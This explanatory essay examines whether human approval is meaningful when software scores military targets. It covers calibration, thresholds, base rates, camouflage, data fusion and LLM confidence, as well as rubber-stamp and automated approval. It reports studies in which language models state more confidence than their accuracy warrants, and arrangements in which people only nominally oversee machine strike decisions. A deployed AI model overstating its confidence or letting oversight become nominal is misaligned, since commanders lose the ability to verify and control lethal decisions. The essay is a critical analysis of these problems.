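# Human approval after automated scoring in military targeting

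## How a target is found, scored and approved

In military use, targeting means selecting what to attack and matching a weapon or other means to it. Much of the work is searching, because somebody has to find a missile launcher in hours of video before anybody can decide whether to destroy it. Armed forces now use software for part of this search. It scans drone footage, satellite images and intercepted communications, and can give each result a confidence score, such as 0.94 for "missile launcher". A person then approves or refuses the strike. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) traces the use of AI in targeting through the US military's Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and notes that many armed forces were expanding that use.

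When a machine scores a target and a person then approves the strike, the person formally makes the decision, because only the person has the authority. But approval comes late in a long process, and how much the person decides depends on what the earlier steps have left open. An invented case illustrates the process.

### A vehicle beside a building

Suppose a drone films a long vehicle standing beside a two-storey building at the edge of a town. The force that flies the drone works roughly as US and NATO forces do under their published doctrine, the US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *AJP-3.9*. In both, a six-phase cycle runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of results. The execution phase contains a shorter sequence, which US forces label find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

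Before the drone takes off, people have already decided what the software will look for, such as missile launchers. The commander has issued guidance on which kinds of target matter most, how to identify them and who may approve what. In a NATO operation, the alliance's political council has also approved the broad sets that targets may come from.

The drone's crew points the camera, and detection software identifies the vehicle in the image as a possible launcher. US planners would now call this an "emerging target", a detection that meets enough criteria to deserve evaluation. They may discard it, add it to the no-strike list (the register of protected people, places and things) or keep looking.

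Intelligence staff then turn other sensors on the same spot to confirm what the vehicle is and exactly where it stands. Fusion software combines the video with a radar return and a nearby radio signal, and a model gives the vehicle a score of 0.94 for "missile launcher". This happens in the "fix" step, usually before anyone has looked closely at the law or at the people in the building. The software nominates, or puts forward for a human decision, any object that scores above a threshold the force has set, say 0.90, so the vehicle appears on an analyst's screen. How far the analyst should trust the 0.94 depends on its calibration, which is how well the model's scores match actual results.

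The staff need positive identification from this step. NATO defines it as giving reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective, and divides it into function and location. A score for "missile launcher" is relevant to the object's function but contains no information about who is nearby.

While the staff work, a sensor stays on the vehicle. If the vehicle drives under trees and the crew lose it, they will probably have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again too.

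*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, divides the checks that follow into vetting and validation. Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind the target is correct and whether the object serves the enemy as recorded in the file. Validation assesses whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may use its weapons. Vetting is the natural place to catch a wrong score, since an analyst who replays the video may recognise a water tanker. Operations staff lead the validation, and a legal adviser reviews the target and may ask for more intelligence before giving an opinion.

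The adviser mainly considers three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

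Specialists meanwhile choose a weapon and estimate the harm it would do to the building and anyone inside. Using a smaller warhead or striking at a later hour may reduce the expected harm, but sometimes nothing will. Ekelhof stresses that the commander receives an estimate, not a certainty. She also names two older programs that help produce such estimates, the Capability Analysis Tool for a weapon's likely effect and DCiDE for collateral damage. Software can therefore supply both numbers the commander weighs, one for what the target is and one for the harm expected from hitting it.

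Approval comes only after these steps. NATO calls the power to approve a target "target engagement authority". A commander holds it and may delegate it to lower levels if the operation's plan permits. In a full targeting board, the commander hears from the chief targeteer, the legal adviser, the director of operations and others, then approves, refuses or suspends the target. The commander may suspend it because the intelligence is too weak, for instance. When a machine has scored or recommended the target, the commander's decision is the sign-off.

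After the commander approves the strike, the order goes to the crew that will fire. They must also identify the target, both before and during the strike, and may find that a bus has pulled up. After the strike, analysts make a first estimate of the damage, and fuller assessments follow. These also help in checking the score, because they offer the best chance of learning whether the vehicle was a launcher. But they are uncertain because, as Ekelhof notes, harm to civilians may not be visible from the air, and finding it can require people on the ground.

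NATO's doctrine makes commanders responsible for targeting, and nothing in the sequence transfers that responsibility to a model. The commander's sign-off on the vehicle is a real decision, but the commander chose among very few options and did not select them case by case. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel arguably perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and the scoring software works in their part of the process, which is finding, fixing and tracking. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that software that ranks targets influences which ones the user sees and attends to. A commander can refuse the vehicle, but can hardly ask about the forty other vehicles that scored 0.70 and never reached the screen.

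### Planned strikes and strikes at short notice

How much the checks can achieve depends on the time available. Armed forces distinguish deliberate targeting, which prepares strikes on targets already known to exist, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. According to the US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, the category depends on whether there is enough time to put the target into a plan, which planners can do for most mobile targets. The annex explicitly warns against sorting targets by whether they are buildings or vehicles.

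The vehicle could be handled through either process. If the strike is planned, analysts may have known about the launcher for a month and studied the missile unit it belongs to, work that in Ekelhof's account can itself take many months for a large system. By the time the commander puts the launcher on the list of approved targets, staff from several commands have reviewed the file more than once in a working group, lawyers have checked it, and the coordination board has discussed it. The 0.94 is then one item in a large file. On the day of the strike, the crew still find, fix and track the vehicle, but they do so to confirm decisions that others have already made, or to cancel them if something has changed. A planned strike may also be "on call", meaning that staff prepare it in advance without setting a time.

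Suppose instead that the drone found the launcher ten minutes ago and the launcher may leave in another ten. The same questions and law apply, but the folder contains less. The score may be the most definite thing in it, and an analyst who doubts the score has little to check it against except the video that the model has already processed.

US doctrine allows a still shorter path when the system that detects and identifies a target can also attack it, as an armed aircraft with its own sensors can. Finding and fixing may then happen almost at once, and targeting and engaging may follow after what the US Department of Defense describes as "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". One aircraft may carry out every step from finding to assessment. For targets that commanders rank as time-sensitive, NATO accepts that success may require a higher level of risk. Because time is short,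 US doctrine is to do as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible beforehand, so that the officer on the scene can act on the commander's known intent. That is sensible, but it also moves judgement to a time before anyone has seen the particular vehicle or building.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that faster decisions can lead to attacks before better information about the target arrives, or before anyone discovers that civilians are present. However, an experienced targeting professional told Ekelhof that more time had not always brought greater success, though nearly any US or NATO planner would welcome it. NATO's targeting procedures do not apply to close combat or self-defence.

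### Support, autonomy and the loop

Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to a person is a decision-support system. Blanchard and Bruun write that such systems can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions, including targets to nominate. They need not involve AI. Armed forces have used computer aids for decades, some as simple as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the standard term with some reluctance because "support" implies that the software helps the person who decides, and they think that in many cases it appears to diminish that person's role.

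The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets policy for such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can attack without further input, according to the text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive dropped the word "human", which had stood before "operator" in the 2012 version, but it defines an operator as a person, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). The definition does not require AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

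The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, which attack only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a missile that steers itself to the ship its crew chose. People constantly confuse these categories, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes.

Public debate tends to use looser terms, which describe a person's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, no strike takes place until somebody permits it. With a person on the loop, the system proceeds unless somebody intervenes. An inattentive officer would therefore delay a strike under the first arrangement but let it through under the second. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene, or is in a position to, once the system is running.

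The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are useful, but they describe only a person's position in the process, not how much that person knows or when they gave permission. In an example from Ekelhof, the aircrew flick a "consent" switch at the start of the mission, and the aircraft's defences then release chaff and flares as soon as they detect jamming. The crew could be called in the loop because they consented, or out of it because they have no part in any particular release. The distinction hardly matters for flares, but it would matter a great deal for the vehicle beside the building.

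A system's category can also change with how a force configures and commands it. Blanchard and Bruun show this with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. In manual mode, the Patriot detects and selects an incoming object and the operator decides whether to engage it, so up to that point the machine supports a decision. In auto-fire mode, it engages the selected object by itself, though the radar and the object on the screen may be the same.

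The same would be true of the vehicle's score of 0.94. It supports a decision when it goes to an analyst, but sending it straight to the release mechanism of an armed drone would make the drone an autonomous weapon, even if the model stayed the same. The difference between these arrangements can be small. Blanchard and Bruun point to experimental programmes that connect decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that the software cues a weapon automatically and the human user takes only the last step. They add that even without such a connection, a system works in practice as an autonomous weapon if operators passively approve whatever it recommends, although a person has signed off every strike.

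## What a confidence score measures

The 0.94 on the analyst's screen comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Suppose the classes are missile launcher, water tanker and bus. The classifier passes the image's pixels through many layers of multiplication and addition and produces one raw number for each class, say 5, 2 and 1. These numbers have no unit. To turn them into scores, the software commonly applies the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of all three. That gives 0.936 for the launcher, 0.047 for the tanker and 0.017 for the bus. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines the confidence score as the highest of these, here the launcher's 0.936.

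Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that the function does not guarantee that the scores match how often the classifier is right. In its example, a network that judged whether images contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1. Because the scores must add up to 1, software that can choose only among launcher, tanker and bus divides the whole score among them even when the object is a crop sprayer, and launcher may get most of it.

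### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(correct | score = s) = s

If scores are calibrated, 90% of all cases that score 0.9 prove correct. Calibration describes a group of cases, so if the vehicle's 0.94 is calibrated, about six in every hundred objects with that score are something else, and nobody can tell from the score whether this vehicle is one of them.

To test calibration, engineers need cases whose true answer somebody has established. They sort these into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

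ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections score about 0.95 and 85% of them are right, while the other 400 score about 0.60 and 55% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the detections, which here is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. Lane (2025) counts 82 major alternatives in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

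A poorly calibrated classifier is often easy to correct, at least for the conditions of the test. In temperature scaling, engineers divide all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax, choosing the constant that makes the scores best match the results. With a constant of 2, the vehicle's 0.94 becomes 0.74. The image is the same and "launcher" is still the top label, but an analyst would probably read the two scores very differently.

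A well-calibrated score can still be useless. If 2% of a population are fighters, software that gives every person a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish fighters from anyone else. It is also not always obvious what "correct" means. Detection software draws a box around each object, and engineers usually count the box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is at least half. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) examines infrared drone images in which people fill less than 0.1% of the picture. On a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap of only 0.30, even though it is visibly on the person. Of the detections that failed the overlap test with no other person nearby, 83.8% passed a test based on distance instead.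 When Zhang and Su trained the detector to match its scores to the overlap test, its calibration became slightly worse. Their work concerns civilian uses such as search and rescue, but the same geometry applies to a military drone filming from high up.

### The threshold is a choice about errors

The software nominates a person when their score passes the threshold. In an invented population of 100,000 people, 2% are fighters, and the software scores everyone. A loose threshold flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else. A stricter one flags 60% of the fighters and 0.5% of everyone else.

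| | Loose threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters nominated | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Others nominated | 4,900 | 490 |
| Fighters missed | 200 | 800 |
| Nominations that are correct | 27% | 71% |
| People sorted correctly, out of all 100,000 | 94.9% | 98.7% |

Under the loose threshold, most nominations are wrong because 5% of 98,000 people (4,900) is far more than 90% of 2,000 (1,800). Overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row, is a poor guide to how many nominations are correct, since software that nominated nobody would score 98%. At the loose threshold, the software sorts almost 95% of people correctly, but nearly three in four of the names on its list are wrong.

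The general formula uses the base rate (b), the share of true targets caught (c), and the share of non-targets flagged (f).

Share of nominations correct = bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f)

"False-positive rate" can mean either f, which is 5% under the loose threshold, or the share of nominations that are wrong, which is 73%. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) defines the term the first way but uses it the second way in a worked example. An officer who hears "a false-positive rate of 5%" should ask which meaning is intended.

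Moving from the stricter to the looser threshold adds 600 fighters and 4,410 people who are not fighters to the list, so only 12% of the additional names are right. Whether to accept that depends on what a missed fighter may do, what happens to a person on the list, and how many of the wrong names analysts can be expected to catch. Data can supply some of these quantities, but a person has to decide how much of one error to accept to avoid the other. In Wolf's example of the same dilemma, 99% of the people who match a profile completely are targets, but only half of all targets match it completely. Requiring a full match therefore misses half the targets, while accepting a 90% match finds more of them but puts more civilians on the list. Wolf expects commanders to quantify both errors and balance them, and uses Lavender as an illustration. This Israeli system reportedly rated most residents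 of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a set threshold as targets.

Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides whether a typical name on the list is more likely to be right or wrong. The officer who later approves a strike on one person may have had no part in setting the threshold.

The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the force applies the stricter threshold in a district where only 0.2% of people are fighters, and the software flags the same shares of fighters and non-fighters as before. Of 100,000 people, it now nominates 120 fighters and 499 others, and the share of correct nominations falls from 71% to 19%.

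A calibrated score already reflects the base rate, but only the one in the data engineers used to calibrate it. Suppose half the people in that data were fighters, which is convenient for training. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among fighters as among others. In the population of 100,000, others outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so for every nine fighters with that score, 49 other people have it too. A person in this population who scores 0.9 therefore has about a 16% chance of being a fighter.

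### When the field differs from the training data

A war can differ from the training data in more than its base rate. A classifier learns whatever separated the classes in its training images, which may be the outline of a launch tube or the sand that the launchers stood on. If netting hides the tube, or the launcher moves into a forest, the classifier still produces a score. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, finds that calibration often fails under such changes. Scores can be too high or too low, and the error can vary with the object's class, size and region. Temperature scaling helps little, because engineers fitted the constant to the old conditions. To refit it, they would need reliably labeled images from the new setting, and in a war somebody would first have to find out what the objects really were.

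Camouflage can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 images of 15 classes of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision, which combines naming the object with locating it on a scale up to 100, was 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. It was 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves the shape visible. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground in which a vehicle was plainly present, so the difficulty was mainly in telling similar vehicles apart. When Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, the result on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. Their test set had only 303 camouflaged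 images. They also measured accuracy, not calibration, so their figures don't show whether the confidence scores fell along with accuracy, which would at least have given an analyst a warning.

Radar recognition has a similar gap between the test and the field. According to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), classifiers achieve near-perfect results on the carefully prepared images of the standard MSTAR collection, yet developers usually set the threshold for "unknown target" by trial on a few samples. Outside the collection, classifiers face conditions that *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) says they should withstand, including unfamiliar poses, partial cover, radar noise and jamming. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio write that deep-learning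 classifiers generally lack confidence estimates that reflect their performance. They propose replacing the single answer with a set of possible classes that contains the true one at an error rate the user chooses. For the vehicle beside the building, an analyst might find "launcher or water tanker" more useful than a score of 0.94.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an older news report, describes a US Air Force algorithm that was thought to succeed 90% of the time, when its real success rate was nearer 25%. The report also notes how hard it is to collect pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from enough angles. Weather alone may reduce accuracy. According to the Brennan Center, Maven's software reportedly recognised tanks about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow.

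Software that scores people usually relies on what Wolf calls proxy features, which are signs that tend to go with being a fighter but don't make someone a fighter. Examples in media reports about Gaza include frequently changing phones or addresses and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Fighters who learn of these signs can avoid them. Civilians who flee the fighting also change addresses, so scores may fall for fighters and rise for civilians.

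In *Military AI*, Oktenli compares a confidence score of 87% within the range of situations that testers have covered with the same score outside it. The second score means almost nothing, but the operator sees the same number. Oktenli proposes displaying every score with the conditions under which it holds and reducing the system's authority when a case falls outside them. Procurement officers could write that into a contract, but the system would need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar cases, and the radar work suggests that this is difficult.

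### Many sources, one number

Combining sources is sensible when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a vehicle like the one in the drone's video has a 10% chance of being a launcher before anybody looks closely. The image is ten times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is not, and so is the nearby radio signal. If the image and the signal are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 100:9, and the merged score is 92%.

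Now suppose that both programs depend on an old file that places a missile unit at this address. The radio software attributes the signal to that unit because of the file, and the image software treats the file as a hint. The two results then count as only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 10 to 9 and the chance is about 53%. A fusion program that assumes independence will still display 92%. Lane notes that calibration matters particularly when people combine the outputs of several systems, and this double counting is one reason.

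ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes a hypothetical naval case. A system combines satellite images, intercepted signals and movement patterns into a 94% confidence score for an attack craft. The officer has no time to ask whether the intercepted signal came from the vessel in the image, or whether the training images included that type of hull from that angle. She could easily raise either doubt if she saw the sources separately.

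A merged score can hide the age of data as well as its origin. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports on flawed American target databases and a missed note identifying one site as a school. The no-strike list can also be out of date, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* acknowledges, and users choose which other data sets the software checks. Newer sources, such as recent photographs, could expose an old error if the software flags the conflict instead of averaging the sources together. Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (cited in GZERO Media, 2026), which is too many for anyone to compare by hand.

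### When a language model states its confidence

Maven now also includes large language models, which can supply a confidence figure on request. Unlike an image classifier, a language model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right.

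The results vary a good deal with the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. On one set, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then estimated the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, their estimate was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. They tended to be underconfident on easy tests. Because the bias grows as questions get harder, subtracting a constant would not correct it, and it is worst where a user most needs a warning that the answer may be wrong.

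ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% earns 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367, and five of the fifteen did worse than the guesser. One human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not isolate calibration, but a model that scores worse than an honest guesser is plainly stating too much confidence in wrong answers.

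A badly calibrated confidence score can still help to rank cases. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to estimate its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems. Still, when a problem it solved was paired with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. An analyst could use such scores to decide what to examine first, but not to decide how much error to accept.

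The way a model is asked for its confidence about an image affects how well calibrated its answer is. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compared six ways of asking GPT-4o-mini for its confidence about 500 synthetic targets with simple colours, shapes and patterns. Accuracy stayed between 0.89 and 0.93, but calibration differed substantially. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied a model's own description of a picture and its reasoning, and found that its stated confidence in what it saw barely changed in roughly 64 to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, the share was 70 to 79%. These experiments used no real military targets, so they cannot give an error rate for Maven, but they are a reason to test confidence scores on the specific task before an analyst relies on them.

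### Four claims behind one score

Even a perfectly calibrated score answers only the question its developers trained it on. A commander who reads 0.94 might take it as support for any of these claims:

1. The object is of this type.
2. This is the right individual.
3. The target is lawful now.
4. The strike is worth its harm.

A classifier is designed to determine the type of a person or object. Establishing identity requires a further match, for example between a face and a photograph or between a phone and its owner. Wolf separates the two steps because each adds its own errors. If there is a 90% chance that a named man is a fighter and a 90% chance that the man in the house is the one named, the chance that both are true is 81%, assuming the errors are independent. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an error of identity rather than type, because the attackers mistook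 the embassy for another building.

Lawfulness depends on facts and rules that a score for type or identity leaves out. A fighter who has surrendered has the same face, phone and history as before, but is no longer a lawful target. Wolf finds few signs that states use or plan to use software for the legal judgement. Software could come closer to that judgement by detecting conduct such as carrying munitions for an armed group, but people would first have to decide that this conduct makes somebody a lawful target. Calibration is also harder to define for lawfulness. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard definition assumes one true label for every case. Where qualified people disagree about who counts as a fighter, software calibrated to the majority's labels reflects the majority's view.

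No label records whether a strike is worth the harm it causes. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support software may reduce this assessment to a computation when the law requires a commander's judgement. Software can forecast deaths, and analysts could in principle check the forecasts against later counts, although *From Reliability to Fit* notes that calibration and similar checks help least when the output concerns the future. But later counts can't show whether the deaths were excessive, because that depends on how much the military advantage was worth. With a reliable forecast of four civilian deaths, the commander would still have to decide whether destroying this launcher justifies them.

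## What counts as approval, and whether a machine can give it

Suppose the commander decides that destroying the launcher is worth that harm, and approves the strike. The vehicle and its score of 0.94 have not changed, but the crew now has permission to fire. Approval is an act by someone with authority that permits a particular strike or a defined class of strikes. A score can be good evidence for that decision, but it does not give the crew permission to fire.

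Predictions, recommendations, vetoes and the execution of a strike are all easy to mistake for approval. "This is a missile launcher" is a prediction, so it is true or false, and somebody can check it against the wreckage. An approval is not true or false but valid or invalid, depending on whether the person who gave it had the power to do so. A commander with that power who mistakes a water tanker for a launcher has still approved the strike. A recommendation favours an act, but the commander may ignore it, and the crew are not allowed to fire on a recommendation alone. The crew can veto an attack if a bus pulls up, although they could not have ordered it. When they fire, they carry out an approval that somebody else gave.

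Failure to object is hard to tell apart from approval, because the strike goes ahead either way. An operator on the loop can stop a strike but doesn't have to approve it. If she lets one go ahead, she may have agreed with it, or she may have been looking at another screen. If the strike had required her approval, we would know that she had acted, but not how carefully.

US officials have discussed moving towards such arrangements for years. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", with people still making the key ethical decisions (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military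 Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. "Monitoring" could describe a commander who approved a narrow class of strikes beforehand, or one who failed to object in time.

### A rule that an inspector could check

Most officers would agree that no score may count as approval. To enforce this, a force has to say what an approval looks like. An inspector could test four conditions:

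1. There is a record of the approval, separate from the model's output.
2. A person with authority over this kind of strike made it.
3. It names the target, the place and the period in which the crew may strike.
4. It lapses if the facts behind it change.

A log entry with only a time and a score of 0.94 does not count as approval. Neither does a colonel's signature on a list of forty vehicles if the colonel may approve strikes only in another sector. Approval to strike a launcher beside a two-storey building does not cover the same launcher after it drives off and parks outside a school. The person who approves a strike should also write down which changes would affect the approval, such as people arriving or the crew losing sight of the vehicle, so the crew don't have to guess.

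The US government already applies similar rules to less lethal work. Pentagon software guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest or a search, though according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, its chief AI officer may now waive such prohibitions. The word "solely" also weakens the rule, because an official can comply by adding almost any second document to the file.

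The most concrete draft procedures for targeting come from an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion. It describes an officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model has scored at 0.94, and a legal officer with thirty seconds to advise. The first officer has been given no procedure and invents one on the spot. The article proposes several that units could try out beforehand. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. Others require a second officer to agree to riskier strikes, and a written record afterwards of the model, its confidence and what people did to verify the target.

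Reading a score aloud could easily become a formality. The legal officer's draft script includes a question that is harder to answer by habit: whether the target is lawful on the verification the force holds "independent of the AI". The correct answer is no if the force has only the score.

A force can meet all four conditions on paper and still break the rule. The simplest way is to use an automated approver, software that issues the permission itself, such as a line of code that writes "approved" whenever the score passes 0.95. To have an answer when an inspector asks whose approval it is, the force has a colonel sign in advance for everything the program passes. The program only adds another threshold. In the hypothetical population of 100,000 people used earlier, nominating at the loose threshold and "approving" at the stricter one produces the same 1,690 names as the stricter threshold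 alone, and 490 of them are wrong.

In the other way, an officer opens each file, signs it and never refuses anything above the threshold. Her records are separate, authorised and specific, but anyone who knew the scores could have filled them in beforehand. Oktenli writes that when a person defers to a score they cannot interpret, the machine has effectively decided and the human has "supplied a signature". An unbroken run of approvals does not prove that this has happened, since the nominations may have been good and she may have checked each one. Whether it has happened depends on whether she would have refused a bad nomination, and a force can hardly learn that from her signatures.

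### A ship's gun in automatic mode

Many warships carry a rapid-firing gun as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar finds and follows an incoming object, a computer checks whether the object's speed and course fall within set limits, and if they do, the gun fires. A missile flying just above the waves leaves only seconds to respond, so nobody approves the individual shot.

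However, somebody ordered the gun into automatic mode, and that order permitted every shot that met the conditions. This is standing approval, given in advance for a whole class of cases. It satisfies most of the rule. An authorised officer gave the order, the ship's log records it, it covers the space around the ship until somebody switches the mode off, and it should lapse when a friendly helicopter is due to land. But it names no particular target, so the rule has to accept a description such as "a fast object on course for the ship" instead. That weakens the rule, because people can write such descriptions as broadly as they like.

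The concession is usually less safe than the example of the gun suggests. Speed and course are nearly the danger itself, whereas changing phones often is only loosely connected with being a fighter. There are also fewer civilians over open sea than in a town, and the officer who gives the order is on board and can see what is around the ship.

DiNapoli discusses a harder example, the unmanned aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside piloted fighters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the pilot would be "calling plays" for them. DiNapoli doubts that this puts the pilot in the loop, since people don't usually say that a football coach who calls a play is in the loop. He also cites a former NATO secretary general who considers a person out of the loop if they give only the initial order. If an unmanned aircraft leaves its mission to deal with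 a threat to the pilot, DiNapoli says its classification depends on where one draws the loop, which is one of his reasons for abandoning the term.

It is easier to say whether someone approved the attack. Someone did if the pilot's orders covered attacks on anything that threatens the pilot's aircraft; otherwise nobody did, however close the pilot was flying. DiNapoli also complains that the loop sets no minimum for how much a person must contribute, and neither does standing approval. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* mentions systems in development whose operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack. An operator who watches three launchers drive into a field and immediately opens a box over it for ten minutes comes close to approving three strikes. If the box covers a district for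 a week, the weapon may attack vehicles that arrived after the operator approved it, next to people nobody had seen.

### Software that refuses

Artillery units already use software that can stop a strike. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff) describes the US Army's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System. The system can check a proposed fire mission against measures that planners have entered to protect the army's own troops, civilian populations, critical infrastructure and religious sites.

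When the system blocks a mission, its refusal raises no problem of authority, because the crew had no permission to begin with. Software that enforces a list of protected sites is applying a refusal that people issued when they wrote the list.

Refusals can still get people killed. If the launcher beside a listed site is firing on the force's own soldiers, a false or outdated entry delays the response. The force therefore needs somebody who can override the block. Because the override permits a strike, it has to meet the same four conditions as any other approval.

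The greater danger is that people treat the absence of a block as clearance. The screen shows "no conflict" for an empty field and also for a school that is missing from the list, so the result means only that the software found no reason to block the strike. Officers seem to know this, because Lowrance and colleagues report that leaders usually confirm with other staff before authorising a mission, probably because they doubt that the system's information is current. Bloomberg News reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with anomalies flagged for a person to review. Such checks could catch a school the list omits, provided the map includes it.

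### A controller that decides how many people look

Lowrance and colleagues' own proposal, which is in West Point's online repository, is for a controller that uses the confidence score to decide, for each target, how many steps a person must check. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day. If an analyst must inspect every detection, targets will wait in a queue, and some will move or open fire in the meantime.

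The controller takes two inputs, the model's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance with a knob. The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to one category and partly to the next, so a small change in a number does not suddenly change the result. In the paper's worked example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four of the nine rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each rule leads to maximum (1), moderate (0.5) or minimum (0) human involvement. If the designer has given those four rules the values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement.

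Lowrance and colleagues reserve the last step, validation and authorisation, for a person at every level of human involvement. At the maximum level, a person verifies the result of every step. At the moderate level, a person steps in only when the confidence or the estimated risk fails to meet a strict threshold. At the minimum level, software finds the target, pairs it with a weapon and estimates the unintended harm without a human check.

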